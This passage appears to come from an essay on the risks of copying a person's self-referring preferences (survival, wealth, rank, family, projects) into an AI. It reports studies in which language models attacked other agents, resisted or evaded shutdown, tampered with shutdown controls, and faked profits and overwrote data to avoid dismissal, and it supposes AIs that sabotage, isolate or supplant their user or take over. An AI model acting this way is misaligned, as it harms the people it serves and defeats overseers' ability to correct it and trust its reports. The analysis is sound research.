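A language model may try to preserve itself before anyone gives it Ann's preferences. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of simple agents that compete for resources on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and each food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The basic prompt included these rules but no goal, not even survival.

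In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test with one added sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. In another test, they told agents to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or across poison that would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in a "game" | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
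|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's 83% may be five attacks in six. Attacking and avoiding the poison also go together less often than they should if one survival instinct caused both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison, but it never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of the trials without food.

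Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up survival habits from human writing, which is full of them. Training text can teach a model to defend itself. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on example answers that argued against shutdown because it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. In a later test, a trained model argued clearly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

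But the Sugarscape-style study didn't vary the training text, and five of its eight models never attacked even though all eight had learned from human writing. Masumori and Ikegami also count sharing and reproduction as survival-oriented, so their explanation fits almost any sensible behaviour. Later training could matter too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

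Role-play is another possible explanation. The prompt listed each agent's parent, descendants and number of steps survived, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings", all of which are good cues for playing a living creature. GPT-4o attacked less in the "game", which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop fits equally well with a model that was playing a starving animal and then switched to playing a contestant.

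*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Lu and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 cases in which one option would probably lead to the model's shutdown and the other would save it by harming people. Each model had to write one thought for users and an "inner thought" that nobody would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1% of the thoughts for users and 93% of the inner thoughts. But asking for a secret thought invites a model to play a character with something to hide. Llama-3.1-8B chose harm in 46% of its inner thoughts, but in only 4% of cases when asked for a single thought. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what a model's real thoughts are.

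In one case study that didn't depend on the models' secret thoughts, four models each managed a company's financial reports and were told that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. Every report was accurate in the two profitable years. In the third year of losses, three of the models each faked a profit in four out of five runs, and the fourth did so in two out of five. Some also overwrote the original data. It is hard to tell whether they were protecting themselves or giving the board the good news it wanted.

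Even when models are told to survive, that goal doesn't fully explain their behavior. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, told 11 models to survive for 13 turns and forbade them to take power from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Some took it even when they had started with enough power to survive, while others almost never did, even when power was scarce.

The evidence for instrumental reasoning is better. When Lu and colleagues reminded models that their mission came first and that they couldn't help anyone after being shut down, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices rose from 8% to 46%. They also warned the model that it would become "useless", so the reminder may have appealed to survival as an end in itself too.

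Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid role-play by giving ten newer models ordinary computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls to finish an analysis. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. When the official procedure couldn't work, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Presenting the situation as a matter of existence made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. But several tasks had nothing to do with survival, so the study mainly shows that models sometimes break rules when doing so is useful.

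Two findings about shutdown are closer to the case of Ann's replacement. Thorstad describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 evaded a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs to keep solving maths problems. In follow-up tests, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that a more capable system would replace them after they were deleted, and the resistance disappeared. A model that valued its own survival for its own sake would have had more reason to resist. But Chin reports that models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. Both results fit a model that wants the work done, because a better successor can finish it and deletion without a successor may leave it undone. Clearer instructions about how to shut down also eliminated the resistance, so the models may simply have misunderstood what the researchers wanted.

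Whatever the source of these habits, a designer who replaces every "I" in Ann's utility function with "Ann" could still end up with an AI that defends itself, because the model had those habits before it was given her preferences. If the designer then trains the model on Ann's letters and diaries, the model will also learn from the writing of someone who wants to live.

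## Own wealth and social rank

Ann and her AI can both go on existing, so a copied wish to live doesn't necessarily set them against each other. A copied wish for money is more likely to, because money is what economists call a rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. When the literal copy divided 100 units, it kept 85.7 that would otherwise have gone to Ann and her daughter.

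An AI could also get rich without taking anything from Ann, for example by selling its services to strangers at night. She would have as much money as before, but less than if the AI had a redirected copy of her preferences, because it would then have given her the night's earnings.

### Money as a means and as an end

Ann mostly wants money for what it buys. Let *u* be the value she places on what she consumes, such as meals, heating and holidays. The value to her of having *m* to spend, *v*(*m*), is then the value, measured by *u*, of the best things she can buy with *m*. It rises with *m* because shops sell things she can use.

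A designer can copy either *u* or *v*. If the designer copies *u*, and it covers only meals, heating and other things for a human body, no purchase raises it for an AI. The AI's *v* is then flat, and it doesn't want money for itself. If the designer copies Ann's *v* instead, the AI wants a growing balance even though it has nothing to spend it on. This mistake is easy to make, because watching Ann choose between jobs at different salaries shows how much money is worth to her but not why. The term 0.6 ln(own resources) in her formula is a *v* of this kind.

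Ann may want some of her money as an end in itself. Broad's list includes the desire to own things or the means of buying them, and some people keep saving long after they have stopped planning to spend. An AI with no selfish terms can also want money, since a redirected copy can use it to help Ann. As with survival, a selfish AI would be less willing to give the money up. If Ann's sister could do more for Ann with the same money, only an AI that valued the money for its own sake would keep it.

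Copying *v* also applies Ann's preferences to amounts of money at which nobody has observed her choices. Suppose she earns 3,000 a month and would stop wanting more at 5,000. She makes all her choices while she still wants more, so a curve fitted to them may keep rising past 5,000. The error does Ann no harm because she never earns that much, but an AI that manages a company's accounts could control more than that from its first day.

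The designer must also decide which money counts as the AI's own. Ann generally controls the money she owns, but an AI agent may control an account that belongs to someone else. If "own resources" means legal property and the law doesn't let an AI own any, the wealth term drops out. If it means whatever the AI controls, Ann's savings count as the AI's wealth as soon as she lets it manage them. If the account holds 100 units and she spends 20 on a holiday, the AI's wealth term falls by 0.6 × ln(100/80), or about 0.13. The AI would therefore have a reason to talk her out of the holiday, even though it might never steal from her.

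### What an AI could consume

Consuming something here means using it up for one's own satisfaction. Ann's coffee is consumption, while the petrol in a delivery van is an input to work. The electricity an AI uses to do Ann's accounts is also an input, however much it uses. It would be consumption if the AI wanted to run its processors as an end in itself. One test is whether the AI would still want the electricity if there were nothing left to do for anyone.

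Several things could count as consumption by this test. An AI that valued its own running time would consume computing power. One that valued only its own perceptions, like the first of Dai's three selfish agents, would consume whatever gave it good inputs. An AI that copied Ann's love of films might process films for itself, whether or not it enjoyed them in any sense she would recognise.

Some limits on Ann's consumption come from her preferences and others from her circumstances. She doesn't want a fourth meal in a day, and a faithful copy of her utility function would include that limit. She never tires of films, so her function has no ceiling for them, but she has only four free hours in an evening. That time limit wouldn't restrict an AI that copied her function and could take in a thousand films at once.

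If a ceiling did carry over, it would make a large difference. Suppose the literal copy valued its own resources only up to 30 units. Given 100 units, it would keep 30 and leave 70 for strangers. Given 1,000, it would still keep 30, whereas the copy without a ceiling would keep 857.

But an AI may try to hold more than it can use. If it ran as 20 copies, each with its own ceiling of 30 units, together they would try to hold 600. Even a single copy might keep a reserve. Suppose a store of 30 units has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A second store that fails independently cuts the chance of losing everything to 0.01%, and a third cuts it to 0.0001%. Each extra store lowers the risk by less than the one before, but it still lowers it, so an AI could keep accumulating long after it had enough to use.

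People's desire for personal wealth may never run out. Many people are far richer than their ancestors and still spend most of their income on themselves and their families. Ann's formula has no upper limit, because a logarithm grows without bound.

### Gaining when Ann falls

Ann and the AI could both become wealthier, but they can't both outrank each other. Suppose five parties hold 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 units of wealth. Ann has 60 and the AI has 50, so she ranks second and it ranks third. If Ann loses 15 units in a bad investment, the AI moves up to second. It has no more wealth than before, but if it wants a high rank among "the people around me", her loss makes it better off.

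"The people around me" is another indexical term. For Ann, it may mean her neighbours and colleagues, but for an AI that works in her house, it may mean Ann and her daughter. If the AI compared itself only with other AI systems, Ann's losses would no longer improve its rank, but she could end up paying for its competition with the neighbours' AI.

Many people would give up real income for a better relative position. Solnick and Hemenway measured this with a survey in 1998 and returned to the subject in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005). In one version of their question, respondents chose between two societies with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. The first option would have halved their own income but put them ahead of others, and 33% chose it. When all the sums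 were four times as large, the share rose to 48%.

If an AI with the same preference chose for a society in which Ann was one of the others, it would give up half its own income so that she had $25,000 instead of $200,000.

Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany a similar question. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, €4,000 while others had €6,000, or no preference. About a third (32.8%) again chose to be ahead. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Germans had to give up only a quarter of their income and had a third option. Fewer of them chose the better relative position for leisure (25.3%) or debt (16.4%), so a single weight for rank would not describe their preferences accurately.

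Some respondents might prefer the poorer society for reasons other than rank, such as environmental objections to economic growth. Behringer and colleagues therefore asked respondents how often they compared themselves with other people. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose the better relative position for income, even after accounting for their views on growth and their satisfaction with their own income.

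Asking Ann directly may not reveal how much she cares about status. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,934 Americans about choices between societies that differed in the respondent's income, the average income and what others thought the respondent earned. When people chose for themselves, they preferred on average to seem poorer than they were. The preference reversed when other participants predicted the most common choice, with a bonus for being right. Their predictions implied that people would give up 0.259% of their income to seem 1% richer and 0.164% to make others 1% poorer on average, or about $130 and $82 for someone earning $50,000.

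Bottan and colleagues attribute the reversal to a taboo against vanity and assume that people who predict others' choices project their own preferences. The predictions might instead show that people think others are vainer than they are. Either way, a designer who relied on Ann's own account could give rank the wrong weight, or even the wrong sign.

Bottan and colleagues estimated that the private satisfaction of being richer than others mattered at most 19.3% as much to people as being seen as richer. An AI that copied this preference could satisfy it easily if it wrote the reports by which people judged it. It would gain by exaggerating its own achievements and, if people compared it with Ann, by leaving out some of hers.

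Some participants' answers implied that they were willing to give up income to make others richer. Bottan and colleagues suggest that these people valued the public services a richer society can afford. A selfish AI could have a similar reason to want Ann to prosper if she paid for its electricity.

### The price of being behind

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a simple model of such comparisons in 1999. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, call it the most cited model of other-regarding preferences. If the AI has *x* units and Ann has *y*, its utility is

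U = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The AI starts with its own payoff and subtracts α for every unit by which it is behind Ann, or β for every unit by which it is ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi describe α as envy and β as guilt. This β is unrelated to the one that measured how reliably Ann picks the better option. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β and that β is less than 1, since anyone with a β above 1 would throw away their own money to reduce their lead.

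*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) reports human values of α and β from an experiment in which 136 people at Tilburg University played 18 short games. In these games they could cooperate, trust each other or split a sum. Players also stated what they expected others to do, which let van Leeuwen and Alger distinguish generosity from optimism. When a single pair of values was fitted to all 112 people whose choices gave usable estimates, α was 0.16 and β was 0.24. These players minded being ahead more than being behind, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

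Van Leeuwen and Alger's full model has a third term, with a weight of 0.10, for what a player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. They call it Kantian morality, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow. The example below omits this term because the term depends on the strategies available in a game, and the example involves only a division of money.

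Suppose first that the AI is behind Ann. The β deduction is zero, so

U = *x* − 0.16(*y* − *x*) = 1.16*x* − 0.16*y*

Each unit that the AI spends lowers its utility by 1.16, and each unit that Ann loses raises it by 0.16. If Ann loses 10 units, the AI's utility rises by 1.6, so the most it would pay to cause that loss is 1.6 ÷ 1.16, or about 1.38 units. It would pay this much even if the 10 units were destroyed and it received none of them.

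If the AI is ahead, the α deduction is zero, so

U = *x* − 0.24(*x* − *y*) = 0.76*x* + 0.24*y*

Giving up one unit lowers the AI's utility by 0.76, and each unit Ann gains raises it by 0.24. The AI therefore gives up a unit only if she gains more than 0.76 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 3.17 units. It would never hand her money, because she would gain only one unit for each unit it gave up. Both results assume that the AI and Ann don't swap ranks.

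For example, with 40 units against Ann's 60, the AI has a utility of 40 − 0.16 × 20 = 36.8. If it spends one unit to destroy 10 of hers, it has 39 and she has 50, and its utility rises to 37.24, though together they have lost 11 units. If the AI has 60 and Ann has 40, its utility is 55.2. Giving up one unit so that she gains three would lower that to 55.16, so it refuses. If she would gain four, its utility would rise to 55.4, so it agrees.

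A new AI owns nothing, so it would start out behind Ann, where her losses raise its utility. Once ahead, it would no longer want her to lose money, but it would value her gains only slightly. The β term thus acts as both a weak concern for Ann and a preference about rank, so it will be hard to remove one without the other.

The AI also has less reason to take from any one person when it compares itself with more people. When the model covers more than two people, the AI averages its deductions over everyone it compares itself with. If it compared itself with Ann and 99 others, and was behind them all, it would give up at most 0.014 units to take 10 from her. An AI that works for one person and compares itself only with her would be the most dangerous to her.

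### How stable the estimates are

A single pair of values for α and β doesn't capture the large differences between people. Van Leeuwen and Alger fit their data much better by dividing the players into two types. Nunnari and Pozzi combined estimates from 40 articles and found a higher average for both parameters, especially α. An AI built to copy these preferences would therefore differ depending on which pair of values it used.

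| Source of the estimates | α | β | Most the AI would pay to take 10 from Ann when behind | Gain to Ann that the AI needs to give up 1 when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Leeuwen and Alger, all players | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.38 | More than 3.17 |
| Van Leeuwen and Alger, larger type (62%) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.07 | More than 1.86 |
| Van Leeuwen and Alger, smaller type (38%) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.53 | No gain is enough |
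| Nunnari and Pozzi, average | 0.467 | 0.331 | 3.18 | More than 2.02 |

The estimates vary, but on every row of the table a literal copy would pay to reduce Ann's wealth. A copy of the smaller type would be the worst once it was ahead, because it would give up nothing for Ann, however much she gained. Language models may not have human values to begin with, since GPT-4o's choices in these games gave a much lower α and a much higher β than people's did when Lu and colleagues fitted the same model to them.

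The finding that players who were ahead were generous is the weaker of the two. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that players valued the logarithm of their winnings, which makes them averse to risk, the model fitted better and the overall β fell to −0.01. In one of the games, the first player can offer an equal split or an unequal one that the other player may refuse. The equal split is safe as well as fair, so a cautious player who chooses it can look like someone who dislikes being ahead. Under the logarithmic assumption, 41% of the players belonged to a type with a β of −0.29, so they *enjoyed* being ahead. An AI that copied their preferences would gain from Ann's losses even when it was already richer than her.

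The example may overstate the willingness to pay to hurt someone because it leaves out the Kantian term. In the most unequal version of the splitting game, one player could accept 15 points while the other got 85, or refuse, in which case both got 10. A player who refused gave up 5 points and took 75 from the other player. With an α of 0.16, accepting is worth 15 − 0.16 × 70 = 3.8, much less than the 10 from refusing. Yet 81% of the players accepted. With the Kantian term, accepting is the better choice for a player who would have made the same unequal offer. The simplified copy is therefore more spiteful than many of the people whose choices were used for the estimates.

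The stakes were also small. A point was worth 17 cents, and players earned €18.80 on average for about an hour. The model is linear, so it implies that a copy would pay 1.38 million units to destroy 10 million of Ann's, but nobody tested stakes like these. Every player also had an equal chance of moving first or second, unlike an AI, which doesn't expect to change places with Ann. Van Leeuwen and Alger note that uncertainty about roles may make people less selfish, so their estimates could overstate how much players cared about each other's payoffs.

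Most importantly, the players were strangers who never learned whom they had played against, and people treat those they work for differently. Ann may envy a stranger's bonus and still work late for a much richer client, out of loyalty, professional pride or a wish to keep the contract. If a designer also copied her attitude to clients, the AI might treat Ann as a client, and its behavior toward her would then depend a good deal on whether she liked her own clients.

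## Own family, friends, groups and projects

Ann cares about many people and things because of how they relate to her, including her daughter, her friends, her clients, her country and the book she is writing. Copying these preferences literally can still go wrong because they contain "my", even though they aren't about her own condition.

Many of these preferences have two parts. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1993) gives the example of wanting to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class will require. She thinks someone should write a book that good, and she wants to be that someone. She finds the same structure in love, where I think someone should make my darling happy and very much want to be the one who does. For Ann and her daughter, the two parts are "that she thrives" and "that I am the one who raises her". Any number of people can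 want the girl to thrive without conflict, but they can't all be the one who raises her.

### What "my child" refers to in a copy

Ann's wish could be for whoever fits the description "my child", which philosophers call a *de dicto* wish, or for one particular girl, which they call a *de re* wish. The two normally lead to the same behaviour, but they would not if the hospital told Ann that it had sent her home with the wrong baby. If her love were purely de dicto, she would immediately transfer it to a girl she had never met. Most parents would presumably go on loving the child they had raised, so much of their love is de re.

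A de re wish about a particular girl is still about her when an AI copies it. But the wish "that I am the one who raises her" also contains "I", which then refers to the AI.

| "My child" refers to | "I" refers to | "That she thrives" | "That I am the one who raises her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The AI | Drops out | Drops out |
| Ann's daughter | Ann | The AI wants Ann's daughter to thrive | The AI wants Ann to raise her |
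| The AI's successor | The AI | The AI wants its successor to thrive | The AI wants to train the successor itself |
| Ann's daughter | The AI | The AI wants Ann's daughter to thrive | The AI wants to raise her in Ann's place |

An AI given a copy of Ann's love for her daughter will want Ann to go on raising the girl only if the copy is redirected. In a literal copy of a de dicto love (love for "my child", whoever that is), "my child" refers to nothing, or to whatever the AI counts as its child, such as its next version. If the love is de re (love for this particular girl), a literal copy makes the AI care about Ann's daughter but also want Ann's place, so it becomes Ann's rival.

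Suppose Ann scores her daughter's thriving from 0 to 10 and adds 4 points if she raises the girl herself. The girl would score 8 if Ann raised her and 7 if the AI did, so Ann values the first at 12 and the second at 7. The AI, taking "I" to mean itself, values Ann raising the girl at 8 and raising her itself at 11. It would want to take over even though the girl would do worse, unless her score would drop by more than 4 points. It could do this in small ways, such as answering her questions before she thought of asking her mother, or booking her piano lesson for the evening when she and Ann usually had dinner together.

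An AI that counts its successor as its child has no plans involving Ann's daughter, but parents will do a great deal for their children. Parfit imagines that Clare, the mother who favoured her own child over a stranger, could save either her child's life or the lives of several strangers. She saves her child, although she believes that the strangers' deaths are a much worse outcome. An AI with the same preference would save its successor over several strangers, who could include Ann.

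Clare regards her choice as wrong but blameless, because it comes from a love she would have been wrong to get rid of. Parfit concedes that we can imagine a better kind of love that switches off whenever other people's lives are at stake, but he thinks people can't have it because human motives don't allow such fine-tuning. That excuse is weaker for an AI, because a designer who writes a utility function can include such a condition, and a new version of a program doesn't need a parent's love as a child does.

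A redirected copy would not be selfish, but it would save Ann's daughter and let the strangers die.

### Friends and countries

Some relations could bring the AI closer to Ann. If "my friend" means someone who talks to me every day and confides in me, Ann may be the AI's closest friend. An AI that literally copied her loyalty to her friends would then be loyal to her. Korsgaard thinks a friend should care whether you achieve your ambitions, even if they have no value for anyone else, and that is about as much as Ann could ask of an assistant.

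The AI's loyalty to Ann depends on their friendship, so if she got busy and stopped confiding in it, it could come to regard another customer as the closer friend. Friendship can also include a desire to be the one who gives support. A person who wants a friend to have someone to turn to is pleased when that friend meets somebody kind, but a person who wants to be the one she turns to may not be. An AI with the second preference would have a reason to keep Ann away from other people.

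For an AI, "my country" could mean the country where its maker is based, where its computers are or where Ann lives. If an Irish official copied her patriotism into an AI from a Californian company, it might advise her in favour of the American side in trade talks. "My team" could likewise come to mean other models from the same company, a bias that researchers can test for directly.

### Agent-relative reasons

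Copying Ann's relational preferences would be safer if they were agent-neutral, meaning that her reasons for pursuing them were reasons for everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that most such preferences are not. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979), he says that anyone has a reason to want a bad headache to stop, but that someone's ambition to become a first-rate pianist gives other people very little reason to care whether they practise. As a rough rule, he thinks that desires people simply find themselves with, such as wanting a pain to end, produce reasons for everyone. Desires that people adopt produce reasons mainly for themselves, and he counts among these the particular concerns for other people that reflect our relations with them.

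He allows two exceptions. Outsiders have a weak reason to want the pianist to succeed, because success is pleasant and failure is painful. They also have a reason to care whether people are free to pursue ambitions at all, just as they have a reason to care about people's health.

An AI with only agent-neutral values would never favour itself, but it wouldn't act as Ann's assistant. In another of Nagel's examples, you and a stranger are both injured, you have one dose of painkiller, and the stranger is in much worse pain. Nagel thinks you should give him the dose. If a robot with only agent-neutral values were carrying Ann's medicine, it would give it to a stranger in worse pain without asking her. It would care about her piano playing only for the pleasure it gave, and if a stranger would enjoy lessons more, it would spend the money on the stranger.

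According to Nagel, ambitions don't spread to other people because an outsider can understand the reasons an ambition provides but can't accept them as his own without adopting the ambition. A literal copy shares Ann's wants, so it adopts her ambition, while a redirected copy has to serve her wants by acting on reasons it only understands. On Nagel's account, an outsider has little cause to do that.

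Korsgaard argues that people should help others with their ambitions out of respect for those who have them, whatever the ambitions are worth in themselves. When a mountaineer talks about the views, the struggle with the elements and the fears she has overcome, a listener can understand why she climbs without wanting to climb. An assistant built on this model would care about Ann's book because it cared about Ann, and only for as long as she wanted to write it.

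Some agent-relative reasons should also carry over to the AI. Nagel imagines that you have been in a car accident on a lonely road and your passengers are badly hurt. At the only house nearby, an old woman locks herself in the bathroom, leaving you with her small grandchild. She might tell you where her car keys are if you twisted the child's arm. Most people feel a powerful reason not to do this themselves, beyond the general badness of a twisted arm, which is a smaller evil than leaving the passengers without help.

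Replacing every "I" with "Ann" would be a mistake. If a designer copies "I must not hurt a child" literally, the rule restrains the AI, but if the rule becomes "Ann must not hurt a child", the AI can hurt the child for her without breaking it. The pronoun in this rule marks who acts, while in "I want to be rich" it marks who gains. The wish to raise one's own daughter is harder to handle because the pronoun marks both.

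### Finishing the book

Korsgaard credits the philosopher Bernard Williams with the point that people's commitments to particular people and projects make them who they are and give them reasons to care about their own lives. Williams called the deepest of these commitments ground projects. They provide a reason to go on living whether or not they are selfish, and some require self-sacrifice. Ann wants dinner tonight on the assumption that she will be alive, but she wants to be alive next year so that she can finish her book.

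A designer who deleted Ann's wish to survive could therefore put it back by copying her book project. If the AI just wants the book to be finished, it has a reason to keep running only while nobody else can finish it equally well. But if it wants to finish the book itself, it can't accept even the best replacement.

Suppose Ann gives 10 points to the book being finished and another 6 to finishing it herself. Working alone, she has a 70% chance of finishing. If the AI takes over her accounts and correspondence, her chance rises to 90%. Assume the AI could also write the whole book itself, just as well as Ann, and would be certain to finish. The table shows the expected utility of each option for three AIs.

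| What the AI wants | Ann works alone | The AI does her paperwork | The AI writes the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the book be finished, and that Ann finish it | 11.2 | 14.4 | 10 |
| Only that the book be finished | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| That the book be finished, and that the AI finish it | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The redirected copy does the paperwork, as Ann would wish. The AI that wants only the book takes the book away from her to help, with no selfish motive. If Ann became certain to finish, that AI would have no reason to prefer its own version, but the literal copy would still prefer its own by 6 points, so it would gain from losing her notes.

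But Ann too would gain 6 points by mislaying a rival's notes if the rival were about to publish the same book, and most authors don't do this. Korsgaard argues that if her own desire to be the one who writes the book were itself a reason for action, she would have a reason to stop other Kant scholars from writing theirs. She says nobody, herself included, thinks she has such a reason, even if she is tempted to feel it in competitive moments. She calls blocking a rival a perversion of ambition, and says the same of trying to stop others from making a loved one happy.

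She also calls it a very familiar perversion, so people evidently do it. Still, if she is right about the structure of ambition, adding 6 points for being the one misdescribes Ann. The wish to be the one makes her work harder, but she doesn't treat it as permission to hold others back. A sum of points can't represent this without a further rule about how she may earn them. A designer who estimated the 6 points from Ann's long evenings at her desk would miss the rule, because it would affect her behaviour only when she had a chance to sabotage someone. The AI would then be as driven as Ann to be the one, but without her rule against holding others back.

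Korsgaard remarks that without the personal element, people often couldn't bring themselves to do arduous work. That is a good reason to encourage ambition in people but not to copy it into an AI, which will work through the night on Ann's footnotes if its utility function rewards good ones.

### The argument about "our own kind"

The widest group Ann belongs to is her species. Effective Altruism Forum user philgoetz argues that an AI that learned values from people would probably end up caring about AIs. The argument accompanies philgoetz's contest entry, a fable about what happens when people copy self-referring values into AIs.

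In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner (2009) uses *de se* for first-personal beliefs and desires, those their holder would express with "I", "my" or "we".

Now suppose that an AI uses inverse reinforcement learning on people and finds that they care about human suffering, human poverty and human rights. It could understand this in any of three ways:

- De re: people care about humans, a particular species. An AI that adopted this value would care about humans too.
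- De dicto: people care about whatever has a certain quality, and humans have it. The AI would try to identify the quality and care about anything that had it.
- De se: people care about their own kind. The AI would care about AIs.

The argument for the de se reading is that it has a higher prior probability than the others, meaning it is more likely before the AI looks at finer evidence. On the de re reading, philgoetz says, people picked one species out of all those on Earth, and it was their own by chance. On the de dicto reading, the qualities people care about all happen to single out humans, which is less of a coincidence if those qualities tend to occur together. The de se reading requires no coincidence, and evolutionary theory predicts it.

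To illustrate how strong this evidence would be, suppose there are a million species. If people had picked one to care about at random, the chance of picking their own would be one in a million, whereas "our own kind" predicts that result with certainty. An AI that began by thinking the de re reading a thousand times more likely than the de se reading would end up thinking the de se reading a thousand times more likely.

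The weakest part of the argument is the random draw on which the calculation depends. Ann did not pick her daughter at random from all the girls in the world. She loves this girl because the girl is her child, but the hospital case suggests that her love is for this particular girl. Similarly, evolution and a childhood among humans could explain why people care about humans without making "my own kind" part of what they care about. If Ann discovered that she was a lifelike android, she would probably go on caring about her neighbours. The de se reading could therefore explain where the concern came from without correctly describing its object.

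A commenter on *On my AI fable and the importance of de re, de dicto* objects that even if the de se reading is right, an AI could learn it as a fact about people without adopting it. An AI that watches a particular human trying to get a cookie will learn that the human wants the human to have a cookie. It won't learn "I want a cookie" unless somebody does extra work to make that happen. The commenter grants that looser proposals, in which the AI is to "learn human values and then want that", may have a problem.

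In reply, philgoetz says that the cookie is a toy example. To help, the AI has to know *why* the human wants the cookie, how hungry she is and how much she cares about her health. It would need to understand human values deeply enough to pursue them while keeping them separate from its own, and philgoetz isn't sure that a rational agent can do this. But people often do. A doctor can understand why a patient wants a cigarette without wanting one himself, and Nagel's outsider understands the pianist. Designers who build the AI to maximize the human's reward have also already decided that the cookie is for her, although philgoetz doubts that anyone can change what copied values refer to without damaging them.

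The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the commenter defends inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed objective of helping people, while philgoetz attacks the idea of an AI that adopts human values as its own. Philgoetz's argument does have force against that idea. *Selfishness, preference falsification, and AI alignment* likewise calls the phrase "human values" effectively indexical, which would make it similar to "my values".

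People also care about non-human beings. They give money to animal shelters, and *Moral Alignment*, another forum post, calls for AI that is good "for all beings everywhere". Even philgoetz asks elsewhere why altruism limited to humans should be any better than altruism limited to Germans, a question that someone who cared only about their own group would be unlikely to ask. An AI that noticed this would have evidence for the de dicto reading, with the relevant quality being something like the capacity to suffer rather than membership of a species.

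How well humans would do under that reading depends on which quality counts. If it is the capacity to suffer, humans are included, and the AI counts itself only if it can suffer. If it is intelligence, which philgoetz says people use to justify their treatment of other animals, a clever enough AI would rank itself above humans. In the fable, the AI meets the humans' stated standard better than they do, and concludes that AIs should take over as custodians of life on Earth.

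The AI would also see how unequal people's concern is. In the comments on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, one participant says that most humans endorse everyone's right not to be killed, "especially in my own case". An AI that copied this literally would have some regard for Ann's life, because the right is general, but it would give the extra weight to its own life. People's concern for animals is even less reassuring, because humans run slaughterhouses as well as animal shelters, and philgoetz warns that an AI that adopted human values would treat humans as humans treat cattle.

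Another commenter is hopeful because parents can care more about their children than about themselves, and asks why an AI couldn't value humans that much. The argument about "our own kind" doesn't rule this out. But the designer would have to specify that the AI should love humans, because a literal copy of a parent's love would go to whatever the AI counted as its own children.

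## Separating the self-regarding part from the rest

A designer who wants to keep Ann's love for her daughter but leave out her concern for herself has to know where one stops and the other begins, and be able to remove the self-regarding part without changing the rest. Philosophers have argued about where to draw the line, mostly to explain what makes a person's life go well. Whether the parts can be separated is a question for algebra and, to some extent, experiment.

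### Three tests of what a preference is about

Richard Brandt and some other philosophers identified a person's self-interest with what she would most want to do if she were fully informed. By that definition, nobody can knowingly sacrifice anything, not even a soldier who dies for his comrades. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposed that a desire counts towards a person's self-interest only if what she desires could not be the case at a given time unless she existed at that time. "Ann eats a good meal tonight" can't be true unless Ann exists tonight, but "Bob is happy tonight" can. If Bob's happiness makes Ann happy too, only her own happiness counts towards her self-interest. The soldier's comrades can be alive after he dies, so his wish to save them doesn't count towards his self-interest, and dying for them is a sacrifice.

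In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, feeling sympathy for him, and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If satisfying any desire made a life go better, the recovery would be good for Parfit, which he finds implausible. What he calls the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life.

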